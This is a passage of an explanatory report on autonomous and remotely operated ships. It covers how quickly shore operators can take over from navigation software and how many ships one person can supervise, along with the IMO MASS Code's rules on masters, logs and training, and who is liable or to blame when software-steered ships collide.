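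The readings also arrive late, by different amounts. *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), a presentation at a Japanese safety seminar, lists the ability to combine instruments with different delays among the skills that remote operators need. If the radar picture is five seconds old and the ship's position one second old, they are from different moments. In open water, small delays hardly matter, since two ships closing at 17 knots get only about 17 metres closer in two seconds, but in 30 seconds they get about 260 metres closer. A long delay also makes steering harder, because the operator orders a turn, sees nothing happen, adds more rudder, and then finds that the ship is turning too far.

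### Early trials: six ships to one operator

The first large attempt to design this job was MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a European Union project on crewless bulk carriers. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of the project's prototype shore control centre with four master mariners and one ship's engineer. Each operator monitored six ships, and each ship had a dashboard of nine panels that showed green for normal, yellow for abnormal and red for critical. An operator who couldn't solve a problem asked a supervisor, who could then call a captain or an engineer.

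The participants had about two hours to learn the system, then worked through five scenarios over two days: two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that broke the collision rules, and an approach through a channel to put a crew on board. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Some alarms came late because the designers had set the thresholds badly, and at least one never came. "I didn't have the sense of the urgency," one participant said afterwards. Another complaint was that "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines".

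A test with five people at a prototype can't show how often trained operators would miss an alarm. Its more lasting lesson may be how far the MUNIN design removed the captain from events. The captain was meant to be legally responsible for every ship, but normally heard of a problem only after the software had flagged it, the operator had noticed the flag and the supervisor had passed on the request. On a ship, the officer of the watch can wake the master with a telephone call. IMO has since closed part of this gap in the Code, under which the master should receive alerts directly and at all times.

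### A takeover, step by step

In the earlier crossing encounter, the northbound ship has to give way to the westbound one. Suppose the northbound ship is crewless and its software can't identify a group of lights to starboard, where the ship would otherwise turn. The software calls for help when 12 minutes remain. Most of the times below are assumed for this example.

| Step | What has to happen | Minutes taken | Minutes left |
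|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software recognises that it needs help, and the alarm reaches the shore | 0 | 12 |
| Attention | The operator leaves another task and opens the right ship's display | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Understanding | The operator finds the other ship and checks the lights, the water depth and what the software is doing | 3 | 8.5 |
| Decision | The operator chooses a turn and the master agrees | 1 | 7.5 |
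| Command | The operator takes control from the software and sends the order | 0.5 | 7 |
| Ship's response | The ship swings onto its new course | 2 | 5 |

With five minutes left, a 60-degree turn takes the ship past the other at about 0.7 miles. If the same turn had taken effect at the moment of the alert, the distance would have been 1.7 miles. The takeover avoids a collision, but the delay reduces the clearance by about a mile.

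If the operator spends the first four minutes on another ship's problem, the turn takes effect with only one minute left, and the ships pass about 260 metres apart, measured between their centres. The largest container ships are nearly 400 metres long, so that distance leaves no margin.

Designers can give operators more time by having the software alert them earlier. An alert at 16 minutes would leave the operator nine minutes after all the steps, and a clearance of nearly 1.3 miles. But earlier alerts also mean more alerts about encounters that would have resolved on their own, and operators who get many needless alarms learn to take them less seriously. The other option is better displays, since understanding takes longer than any other step and little can be done about the time a heavy ship needs to turn.

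### How long people need

The three-minute figure for understanding the situation comes from masters of crewed ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from its master's point of view, because it runs without the master until an officer calls. In an online questionnaire, they asked 47 master mariners how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes otherwise.

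The masters said that in the most stressful call of their careers they had needed an average of 3.1 minutes to understand the situation, out of 8.1 available. For the most recent call, the figures were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. That left an average of five to seven minutes for deciding and manoeuvring. But a safe system has to work for slow cases too, and the longest time anyone gave for an emergency was 10 minutes. In the example above, an operator who needed 10 minutes to understand the situation would still be turning the ship when the two met.

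The masters in the survey also had an officer on the bridge to tell them what had happened. Of 37 of the most stressful cases, they rated the officer's briefing effective in 27. They rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. A remote operator of a ship with no crew would have only those alarms and messages, at least at first.

The masters gave these figures from memory, and those whose ships collided may be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire. They also had to walk to the bridge, while a remote operator is probably already at the desk. Wróbel and colleagues mention other studies that put the time to take over at 20 seconds or more for somebody already in the control room. So three minutes may be more than an alert operator needs, but it is surely too short for one who has stopped paying attention.

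Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, measured what people do instead of asking them. Their 32 participants, some of them navigators and others video gamers, supervised simulated vessels. Each person dealt with two critical events. In one, the software detected the event and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to spot it and take over unprompted. The researchers varied five conditions:

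- whether the participant was a gamer or a navigator
- whether they had been watching passively for 5 minutes or for 30
- whether they supervised one vessel or three
- whether they had 20 seconds or 60 in which to act
- whether a decision-support system was available to help them

People did worse with three vessels, with less time, and without the decision support. Longer monitoring made them bored, but that had only minor effects on performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

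The result on boredom is mildly reassuring, but half an hour is short compared with a watch at sea, which usually lasts four hours. Someone monitoring a ship remotely on a quiet ocean could go weeks without an event. With 32 people and five conditions, the experiment could also have missed small effects.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of how people work with autonomous ships and found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. They distinguish operators who follow the incoming information and decide whether to step in from those who wait for the system to prompt them to. Operators who wait can oversee more ships, but they begin each emergency without knowing the situation.

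Recent experiments have mostly tested other parts of the job. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), for example, concerns displays that explain why the software prefers one manoeuvre to another. Participants imagined themselves supervising a ship and studied two encounters with one vessel and two with several. They accepted or declined the manoeuvre that the software proposed, which is much easier than finding one themselves. The researchers told them that time was short but did not test how fast they could react.

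*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) comes closer to testing a real takeover, with five participants overriding a small research vessel during a live harbour trial. The trial was meant to improve the design of the handover, and five people are too few to give a failure rate. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for sound test methods, including a comparison of what remote operators and navigators on the spot understand about the same situation. None of the experiments above made that comparison or tested an emergency at the end of a long, quiet watch, when the danger is probably greatest.

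### How many ships can one person watch?

The economic case for remote operation depends partly on how many ships each operator can supervise. If every ship needs its own operators around the clock, moving them ashore saves money on beds and lifeboats but not much on salaries. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre has supervised three vessels at once for the first time, in a trial with *Yara Birkeland* and two vessels of the company ASKO. MUNIN assumed six ships per operator. Experts interviewed for *Foundation models on the bridge* were asked to imagine being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries.

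The evidence supports much smaller numbers of ships per operator. Veitch and colleagues found that operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Murai had an experienced captain watch four ships while sensors recorded eye movements and heartbeat. The captain's mental workload stayed stable through six scenarios, and where the captain looked depended on how crowded the waters were. But the captain was watching recorded voyages and never had to take over one ship while the other three sailed on. Murai concludes that an operator needs experience of the ship and of the sea area, which is hard to acquire for a large and changing fleet. 前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues (2026) begin their simulator study, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (roughly, "Basic research on monitoring several ships in remote ship handling"), by observing that nobody has yet sufficiently clarified how people make decisions under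 these conditions.

Average workload is a poor guide to how often two ships will need the same operator at once. Suppose each ship calls for help once a day, at random, and each call occupies the operator for 20 minutes. With three ships, the operator is busy for one hour in 24. When one ship calls, the chance that the operator is already helping one of the other two is about 3 per cent, which means about 30 overlapping calls a year. Doubling the number of ships to six doubles the operator's busy time to two hours a day but multiplies the overlapping calls by five, to about 150 a year.

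Even that assumes the calls are independent, and they often won't be. A storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update can affect every ship on the desk at once. Ramidi therefore argues that companies should staff their centres for the worst demand they can credibly expect, not the average. This seems right, but owners may not like paying for extra operators who will usually have nothing to do.

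Under the Code, only one master should be responsible for a ship at any given time, but IMO has set no limit on how many ships one master may be responsible for. Where one desk shows alerts from several ships, the operator should be able to pass some of the ships to another desk, which helps only if that desk is staffed. In an emergency, dedicated operators, "including the master", should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with emergencies on two ships at once can't meet that provision for both. Whenever one master has more than one ship, flag states could ask for a named relief master who is ready to take command of the others.

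### "Always able and prepared"

IMO wants the people responsible for operating an autonomous ship to "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software, "without risk to the outcome of the task". Taken literally, nobody could do this, because an operator may be busy with another ship or have stopped watching closely, the data link may fail, and taking over is one of the moments when people make the most mistakes.

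Other provisions of the Code fit the evidence better. Under these, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility. Companies should design watch duties to keep people attentive, although the Code contains no method for this. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple and independent of that system, and should let a person take control immediately.

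An operator with an immediate override still needs time to assess the situation. In the worked takeover, a perfect override would save the half minute spent taking control and sending the order, but not the three minutes spent working out what was happening. An operator who takes control before understanding the situation may also cancel a correct manoeuvre by the software.

The demand makes more sense as a requirement on the ship than on the operator's vigilance. For every function a person may have to take over, the software should be able to keep the ship safe for longer than a slow operator needs to respond, including any time spent dealing with another ship first. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, came to a similar conclusion about vessels under boatmasters. It considers a total loss of the data connection a critical risk and holds that a competent operator must stay in the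 wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

Before certifying a ship, flag states could test how quickly mariners ashore respond to alerts. The owner would hold unannounced drills late in ordinary night watches, record the time from alert to correct action, and set the software's alert threshold to allow for the slowest responses. If no threshold gives enough time in crowded water, the ship should not be approved to operate there without somebody on its bridge.

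Japanese researchers have been testing a more cautious arrangement, in which at least one certified officer stays on board and keeps final responsibility. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes software that calls for a human if another vessel is going to pass too close within 12 minutes, the figure used in the worked example. On ships of 700 gross tonnage or more, two remote operators then help navigate until two officers have reached the bridge. One operator monitors, reports and steers as instructed, while the second decides when and how to avoid the other vessel. Orders given on board override orders from shore, which override the software.

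This is a good use of experienced mariners ashore. They cover the minutes it takes the crew to wake up and climb the stairs, and they aren't expected to do everything a master on the bridge could do. But the trial assumed daylight, at least 10 miles' visibility and light winds, and because the crew stays aboard, this arrangement would save less in wages than a ship without a crew.

### Where will later judgement come from?

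Today's remote masters learned their judgement at sea. Sixteen certified officers, including nine captains and a pilot, took part in Kato's simulator experiments, working in pairs on a full collision-avoidance exercise and on steering with a communication delay. In questionnaires afterwards about the skills remote operators need, they considered experience on board essential for both roles. Those with at least five years of it tended to combine reports from the crew and the assistant into a wider judgement about the ship and its voyage. Kato suggests that operators who make the decisions may need more than five years at sea, though fewer might be enough if officers on board share the work.

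All sixteen participants were professional mariners, so they unsurprisingly valued professional experience, and the experiments couldn't show how people without it would do. Veitch and colleagues compared navigators with gamers and found that the navigators did no better. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed masters and found almost no correlation between their years of service and their estimates of the time they needed, which also gives no evidence that experience makes people faster.

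These findings conflict less than they seem to. A gamer may be as quick as a captain at steering round a hazard within 60 seconds when it is already on the screen. Experience should matter more when the problem is unusual and the operator has time to think, such as when judging whether a radar echo is a fishing boat with its nets out, or whether the ship will still answer its helm at its current speed and in that swell. The experiments haven't tested this kind of judgement, so the belief that it takes years at sea is plausible but unproven. A fair test would give captains and simulator-trained newcomers the same unusual emergencies and have independent assessors grade their decisions without knowing who made them.

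If sea experience does matter, maintaining its supply is a problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the people who supervised automated plants had mostly learned by doing the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In shipping, the rules on certificates could allow skills to decay. Under STCW, officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by showing at least 12 months of sea service in that time. The MASS Code allows flag states to count remote work as sea service for renewal. An officer who came ashore at 35 could therefore remain a certified master until retirement without sailing again.

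The provision sensibly lets experienced officers keep their certificates when they take the jobs that most need their experience. It covers only renewals, so a newcomer still has to go to sea for a first certificate, and somebody has to offer that newcomer a place on a ship. If every remote master first serves five years as an officer at sea and then works 25 years ashore, the system needs at least one such officer at sea for every five people ashore, or two if half of the officers leave the industry instead of moving into a remote centre.

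Crewed ships can supply experienced mariners for a long time, because they make up almost the whole world fleet. But the owners of crewed ships unfairly bear the cost of training, since a company with crewless ships hires officers whom other companies have trained and has no berths of its own for cadets. Flag states could require such companies to pay for training places on crewed ships as a condition of their certificates.

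Future officers may also learn less from their years at sea. If the bridge is unmanned at night and software resolves most encounters by day, an officer may finish five years of service having made few collision-avoidance decisions. Months on board will then be a poor measure of judgement, and the number of encounters the officer handled, at sea or in a simulator, would be a better one.

Simulators can expose mariners to rare events that they might not meet in a whole career at sea. Ramidi wants training to concentrate on difficult handovers, with poor sensor data, broken communications and conflicting traffic, and wants assessors to grade the quality and timing of decisions. Kato recommends practical drills for the assistants and discussion of difficult cases for those who make the decisions. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has commissioned an outline of a basic course, and EMSA's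 *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* covers how the systems work, safety and security, legal duties and practical training. Regulators can write such a course quickly, but it will take much longer to find out whether its graduates cope in difficult conditions.

### Who favours the move ashore

Masters have an obvious interest in a rule that keeps a human master in charge. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) told its members that the Code had been adopted, and its *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026) includes IMO's statement that the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board, without adding a view of its own. Seafarers' unions have tended to be more critical, because remote operation threatens their members' jobs and, in their view, safety at sea. Their interest in jobs doesn't make their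 safety argument wrong, and the experiments on supervision support part of it.

Operators and equipment makers want fewer people on each ship, and in some countries they may have little choice. Kato says Japan is pursuing autonomous ship projects because it is short of labour. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs its group on autonomous ships, asks the industry to build up operating experience while the code is still voluntary. He says remote operation depends on qualified and experienced personnel, communications and port infrastructure, among other things, and wants them assessed together.

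IMO and the European agency have so far treated the question as one of qualifications and left staffing numbers to each flag state's decision on safe manning. The disagreement over cost will be sharpest when flag states make those decisions, because the number in one ship's manning document sets a precedent for the next ship.

The strongest case for moving command ashore is that it would improve mariners' working lives. Seafarers spend months away from their families, work at all hours, and live beside heavy machinery and dangerous cargo. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed their borders to crew changes, and hundreds of thousands of seafarers had to stay aboard after their contracts ended. A remote operator, who goes home after each shift and can consult a colleague at the next desk, may well make better decisions than an officer in the fifth month of a contract. Working ashore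 could also open careers in navigation to people who can't face years at sea or have small children.

Shore work has its own strains, including night shifts, long hours with nothing to do, and the knowledge that operators may have to watch people die on a screen without being able to reach them. IMO expects companies to plan for the emotional pressure and stress that operators face. Those who stay at sea could also be worse off. The master has to be on board whenever anyone else is, so cutting a crew from 20 to 4 still leaves a master at sea, with less company and fewer hands in an emergency.

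Mariners ashore can also help the people who remain on board. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* compares how the single operator of a small ferry responds when a passenger falls overboard, with and without help from a colleague in a remote centre. The colleague seemed able to take over some of the operator's tasks, provided they could see more of what was happening on board than the technology yet allowed. However, the interviews were with only three mariners, and passenger ferries fall outside the MASS Code.

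## Who answers for a collision when software was steering?

After a collision between two crewed ships, investigators ask the officers of the watch what they saw and why they turned or failed to turn. If software was steering, the people they can question did not make the decision, and nobody can fine, jail or shame the program. The question of who answers for the collision then becomes four questions about who caused it, who pays for it, whom a court may punish, and who deserves blame.

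Even on crewed ships, the person who causes a collision may not be the one who pays for it or deserves blame. An owner who did nothing careless still pays for the damage a careless officer does, and an officer who has a heart attack on watch may cause a collision without deserving blame. Software separates these roles further because more people contribute to each manoeuvre, some of them years earlier.

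### One collision and its causes

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) work through an invented accident in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. A crewless cargo ship is under remote control when the operator ashore sees that it will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course or speed. The data link fails before the operator can send a command, so the ship switches to its autonomous collision-avoidance system. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the poorly maintained camera lenses. The developers trained the system's neural network to cope with one impaired sensor, but not with images this bad. The network can't identify the object ahead in time, so the ship doesn't avoid it.

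The crew of the other ship expect the software-steered ship to follow the collision rules. Their tracking system shows its position, course and speed, but not what it is about to do. By the time they realise it won't turn, they can't avoid a collision. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Clean cameras or a working link would probably have prevented this collision. By this test, the owner's neglect of the lenses, the communications provider's outage and the manufacturer's decision that the system was safe to install are all causes. So is the operator's failure to send a command, though the operator could do nothing about it. Investigators can use the test to decide where to look, but it doesn't rank the causes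 or determine who is guilty or who must pay compensation.

Porter and colleagues assess liability and blame by considering the duties attached to each party's role as well as what caused the harm. A company is liable in negligence if it owed the victims a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. People deserve moral blame only if they could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care that others can expect of them.

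The table applies these conditions to the main parties. Porter and colleagues left out regulators to keep their diagrams manageable, so the flag state row goes beyond their analysis, as do some of the other judgements.

| Party | Part in the collision | Who pays? | Who may be punished? | Who deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Sent no command, because the link failed | The employer, if the operator was negligent | Unlikely | Only if the operator could have warned the other ship and didn't |
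| Shipowner | Let salt build up on the cameras | Liable if the maintenance was negligent | Possible, for an unsafe ship or, if the failure was gross, manslaughter | Yes, since salt at sea is foreseeable |
| Ship manufacturer | Judged the avoidance system safe to install | Liable for negligence or a defective product | Only for a gross failure | Depends on what its tests covered |
| Software developer | Trained a network that failed on bad pictures | Liable in principle, but hard to prove | Only for a gross failure | Depends on whether it could foresee such pictures |
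| Flag state | Approved the ship and its operating limits | Rarely | Almost never | Yes, if it never asked about dirty cameras |

Porter and colleagues assume that the victims' lawyer wins against the ship's manufacturer. The manufacturer is not necessarily the most blameworthy company, since liability often falls on the party whose fault is easiest to prove. They point out that tracing the software's failure to a particular person or firm could be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras.

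The MASS Code would change this case in two ways. First, an autonomous system should, under the Code, be able to detect whether it is still working within the conditions it was designed for. A system that doesn't detect that its cameras are barely working fails that provision, and a lawyer could use the failure against both the manufacturer and the developer. Second, the ship would have a human master, whom the invented case leaves out, though that master could be at the next desk and not know about the encounter until the link had already been lost.

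### Who pays when nobody was careless?

Most seafaring countries, though not the United States, settle collision claims under the 1910 Collision Convention. The ship at fault pays, and if both are at fault, each pays in proportion to its share of the fault. If the collision was a pure accident, or the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss. Families of the dead can claim their whole loss from either ship at fault.

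Suppose the collision does 20 million dollars of damage to the crewed ship and 5 million to the crewless one. If the crewless ship was wholly at fault, its owner owes 20 million. If it was three-quarters at fault, its owner owes 15 million and can deduct 1.25 million, the crewed ship's share of the damage to the crewless one. If a court finds neither ship at fault, the crewless ship's owner owes nothing and the crewed ship's owner bears the full 20 million, even though the other ship's software caused the collision.

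Much depends on what counts as fault when software errs. One approach is to look for a careless human behind the software. English judges did something similar with steering gear in *The Merchant Prince* (1892), when a jammed chain made a steamer hit an anchored ship in the Mersey. The owner blamed the machinery but lost, because new chains stretch and the crew should have allowed for it. In a 1960s case, the *Lady Gwendolen*, which carried stout for Guinness, ran into an anchored ship in fog while its master relied on radar and kept up his speed. The Court of Appeal found the company itself at fault because its managers had never made sure that he used radar properly.

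Owners of autonomous ships can expect to be held liable for a collision if they skip updates, neglect sensors or sail outside the approved limits. But an owner might do everything right and still have a ship that misreads a fishing boat and hits it. If liability depended on finding a careless human, the fishermen would then get nothing from the owner.

The other approach is to judge the manoeuvre itself. If a competent officer would have given way and the ship didn't, the ship was at fault, whoever or whatever was steering. The Convention's wording supports this approach because it refers to the fault of a vessel, although its drafters can only have had people in mind. It also makes owners liable for the errors of a pilot whom local law required them to take aboard. If owners must pay for that pilot's errors, it is hard to see why they shouldn't pay for the mistakes of software they chose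 and save money by using. No court appears to have settled the point.

Owners can usually cap what they pay, whatever their ship's share of the fault. The main treaty on limitation of liability bases the cap on the ship's tonnage. For a ship of 10,000 gross tonnage, it is about 9 million dollars for property and about 18 million for deaths and injuries. Even if the crewless ship was wholly at fault, its owner would pay less than half of the 20 million. Owners lose the cap only if they personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly knowing that it would probably happen. An owner who kept a ship at sea after its records showed it repeatedly failing to detect small boats might come close to losing the cap.

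The cap on liability protects owners, charterers, managers, operators and anyone whose actions they are responsible for. It probably doesn't protect a software developer that sells its product to a shipyard, so victims whose losses exceed the cap have a reason to sue the developer too.

### Claims without proof of fault

Under a 2001 convention on pollution from ships' fuel, the shipowner must pay for spill damage even if no one was careless, with a few exceptions such as war. After the hypothetical collision, a coastal town could therefore recover its cleaning costs without proving anything about the software, while the families of the drowned seafarers would have to prove fault. It is strange to make compensation easier to get for a cleanup than for a death, and crewless ships will make this harder to defend.

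Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, suggests that a spill caused directly by technology might not count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because the convention treats pollution as something humans do. The worry seems overdone, since the definition covers what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and somebody fuelled the ship and sent it out.

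Product liability would help the families. Under a revised European Union directive, software is a product, and its maker is liable for deaths and injuries caused by a defect even if the maker wasn't negligent. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a maker to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the directive doesn't cover property used only for work, so a fisherman could claim for a broken leg but not for damage to a boat he uses only for fishing commercially. Software can also make a bad turn without being defective, because the directive requires only that a product be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

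A simpler reform would make the owner of an autonomous ship strictly liable for any collision it causes. Victims would know whom to sue. Owners would insure against the risk and try to recover the cost from developers, and they would know better than victims which developer to pursue. But if an autonomous ship and a crewed one made the same blameless error, only the autonomous ship's owner would pay, so a technology that might prevent collisions would cost more to insure. Courts could instead treat the software's errors like an officer's under the existing Convention, which would close most of the gap for victims without putting autonomous ships at this disadvantage.

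Autonomous ships may benefit cargo owners even without legal reform. Under the rules that govern most sea carriage, a carrier isn't liable for cargo lost through a navigational error by its master, crew or pilot. Software is none of these, so the carrier might lose this defence when software is steering.

### What IMO's Legal Committee has decided

IMO's Legal Committee, which is responsible for the liability treaties, has so far decided very little. It finished reviewing them in 2021 and, according to PortNews, concluded that they can accommodate autonomous ships without major adjustments, though some may need interpretation or amendment on the roles of the master and the remote operator. In March 2025, the committee changed its road map on autonomous ships to match the dates set by the Maritime Safety Committee, according to IUMI's *Report from IMO’s Legal Committee (LEG 112)*.

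The MASS Code does not address liability, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson in *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026). The most detailed work on liability is going on outside IMO's committees. The Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, set up a working group on autonomous ships in 2017 and began drafting a paper on liability in 2022 (CMI, 2024).

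Leaving the treaties unchanged is defensible while there are few autonomous ships and no judgments to learn from. But national courts will then have to settle the hard questions case by case, and they may reach different answers. One court could hold an owner liable for a software error that was nobody's fault, while a court in another country rejects a similar claim. Victims' lawyers will choose where to sue, much as shipowners already choose where to register their ships.

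### "Responsible at all times"

IMO has been much firmer about the master. It reported that a joint working group of its safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed in April 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever the degree of autonomy. The final Code keeps this position. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times" and should have the means to intervene when necessary.

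IMO doesn't explain what "responsible" means here. In the terms used by Porter and colleagues, the provision gives the master a duty. It doesn't make the master liable for compensation, and it can't make the master deserve blame for a turn nobody could have stopped. But prosecutors and newspapers may read it as establishing the master's guilt as well.

Porter and colleagues also suggest that a reasonable duty should be clear, suit the circumstances, be achievable, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The master's duty to be responsible is clear enough. But the experiments on takeovers and on watching several ships give reason to doubt that a master ashore can always fulfil it or avoid conflicting duties.

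Friedman argues that the IMO's draft Code contradicts itself because it defines autonomous functions as needing no human intervention and then requires human oversight of them. She therefore questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice. The definition and the requirement are compatible if people oversee a function without taking part in each decision, but that reading weakens the claim that the master controlled what happened.

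The Code also gives some duties to companies. Those that develop, deploy or operate software should have ways to ensure accountability for it, and an auditor should be able to trace the software to them. If different companies run the ship and the remote operations centre, the documents should set out the relationship between them. After a collision, these documents will matter more than the sentence about the master, because they show who had agreed to do what. But a company can ignore this advice without penalty.

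### Reconstructing the decision

Responsibility for a collision can't be settled unless somebody can find out what the software did. Under the Code, a ship's logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a complete record of its operations, including automated decisions. The company should store them electronically for at least 30 days, in a form that investigators can use. Whatever protects the data on board should survive an accident, and the remote operations centre should keep its own records in tamper-proof storage. The rules on voyage data recorders, the ships' equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

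Keeping a ship's records for thirty days is enough only if someone notices the collision in that time. A big ship can run down a small wooden boat without a jolt, and if the ship has no crew, nobody aboard will hear a shout. If the wreckage turns up six weeks later, the ship may already have overwritten its record of the collision, even though the families have two years to sue under the 1910 Convention.

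Storage is not a serious obstacle. Eight cameras recording at 10 megabits a second each produce about 26 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on a few hard drives. Keeping everything for two years would take 24 times as much space. But if the ship kept only its close encounters, and these added up to an hour a day, two years of footage would also take about 26 terabytes.

The IMO doesn't list what "complete" covers. To reconstruct a neural network's decision, investigators need the raw sensor data, the exact version of the software, and the settings that determined how much weight it gave each hazard. If the owner has updated the software since the collision, rerunning the encounter shows only what the new version would do. The logs should also show who was master at each moment, since a collision could happen during a handover.

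Another weakness is that the Code lets the flag state and accident investigators ask for the logs but has no such provision for victims or the other ship's owner. Many courts can order disclosure, but a victim's family must first sue, often in a foreign country and without knowing whether it has a case.

### How courts punish watchkeepers today

The frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS* after the frigate's officers mistook the moving tanker for something stationary. The frigate's officer of the watch was the only individual to stand trial. In 2023, a Norwegian district court convicted him of negligence and gave him a suspended sentence of 60 days. He appealed, so that ruling may not be final. Norway's accident investigators had described a much wider failure. The tanker's bright deck lights hid its navigation lights, the traffic centre ashore had lost track of the frigate,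 and the navy had put officers with limited experience in charge of watches.

In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was at anchor off the Humber estuary in England, killing a member of *Solong*'s crew. *Solong*'s master was alone on the bridge and the ship was on autopilot. In February 2026 a London jury found him guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. He had told the jury that he meant to switch to manual steering and must have pressed the wrong button.

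*Solong* was on autopilot, so in one sense software was steering. Nobody suggested that the autopilot shared the guilt, because its job was to hold a course and the master's was to watch for other ships. But if an owner installs a system designed to avoid collisions, a watchkeeper who relies on it is doing what the employer intended, and a prosecutor must show that the reliance itself was grossly careless.

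English law would probably decide the clear cases correctly. To convict a person of gross negligence manslaughter, a jury must find a breach of duty that exposed the victim to a serious and obvious risk of death and was bad enough to be a crime. A remote master who ignored alarms for half an hour would be in much the same position as the master of *Solong*, while one whose link failed would not. The hard case is in between, where a master with two minutes to decide believed a screen that labelled a trawler as a buoy.

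Lesser offences do not require a guilty mind. Porter and colleagues point to British regulations under which the owner, and any person responsible for the conduct of the ship, commits an offence if the ship breaks the collision rules. They can escape conviction by showing that they took all reasonable precautions, so if software breaks the rules, the owner already has to prove this in court. It is also an offence under British law to operate a dangerously unsafe ship or to operate a ship unsafely.

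Seafarers fear detention as well as conviction. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck the tanker *Hebei Spirit* while it lay at anchor off South Korea, and the tanker spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. South Korea held the tanker's master and chief officer for about 18 months. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session* (2025) lists new guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes. In *Legal Committe (LEG 113)*, IMO's secretary-general, Dominguez (2026), said everyone must work to eliminate the "unfair criminalization" of seafarers. Commanding a ship from shore would at least keep the master out of foreign ports, where police could detain them.

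A master ashore also raises a question of jurisdiction. After the French steamer *Lotus* sank a Turkish ship in 1926, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and the world court allowed it. Governments disliked the result. Today, under the Law of the Sea convention, only the flag state or the person's own country may prosecute a master, or anyone else in the ship's service, over a collision on the high seas. If an Indian master in Norway commands a Liberian ship that kills Filipino fishermen in mid-ocean, Liberia and India may prosecute, but Norway, where the master and the evidence are, may not. An engineer at the software developer is probably not "in the service of the ship", and so may have less protection than the master. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists remote operations centres outside the flag state among the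 subjects for the group to consider.

Companies are harder to convict than people. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, British prosecutors charged its operator with manslaughter. The case collapsed because the law required that someone senior enough to represent the company be personally guilty, and the mistakes had been spread over many people. Parliament changed the law in 2007, 20 years after the disaster, so that a jury can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work. Deaths at sea could therefore go unpunished long before ships carried software that could navigate.

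### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that software creates a gap in responsibility that no legislature can close. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it and predict it, at least in general terms. Nobody fully controls or predicts a machine that learns its behaviour from data, so it may do terrible harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Porter and colleagues argue that the machine can't be responsible either, because it can't choose to act differently.

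In their invented collision there is hardly any responsibility gap, because the owner could have foreseen that salt would build up on the cameras and could have cleaned them. Most real accidents will probably also involve ordinary carelessness by someone. Sceptics of the responsibility gap are right that "the algorithm did it" will often be an excuse, and Porter and colleagues warn that companies may hide behind the complexity of their systems.

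The problem is real in the cases that remain. Suppose the owner kept the cameras clean, the developer trained the network on millions of pictures, the flag state tested the ship, and the network still mistook an unusual raft for floating debris and ran over it. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error, but the developer could have foreseen that errors of this kind would happen at some rate, just as a car maker knows that some brakes will fail. The developer is blameless for the raft only if that rate was low enough to accept and it told the owner about the rate honestly. So the gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, because people can answer for the risk they chose to run even when they can't answer for the event.

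The opposite danger is that someone is blamed who shouldn't be. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. According to Porter and colleagues, this happens because everyone can see that the operator failed to do the job of stepping in, while a decision made in a developer's office three years earlier is nearly invisible. The operator is also often the easiest person to sue.

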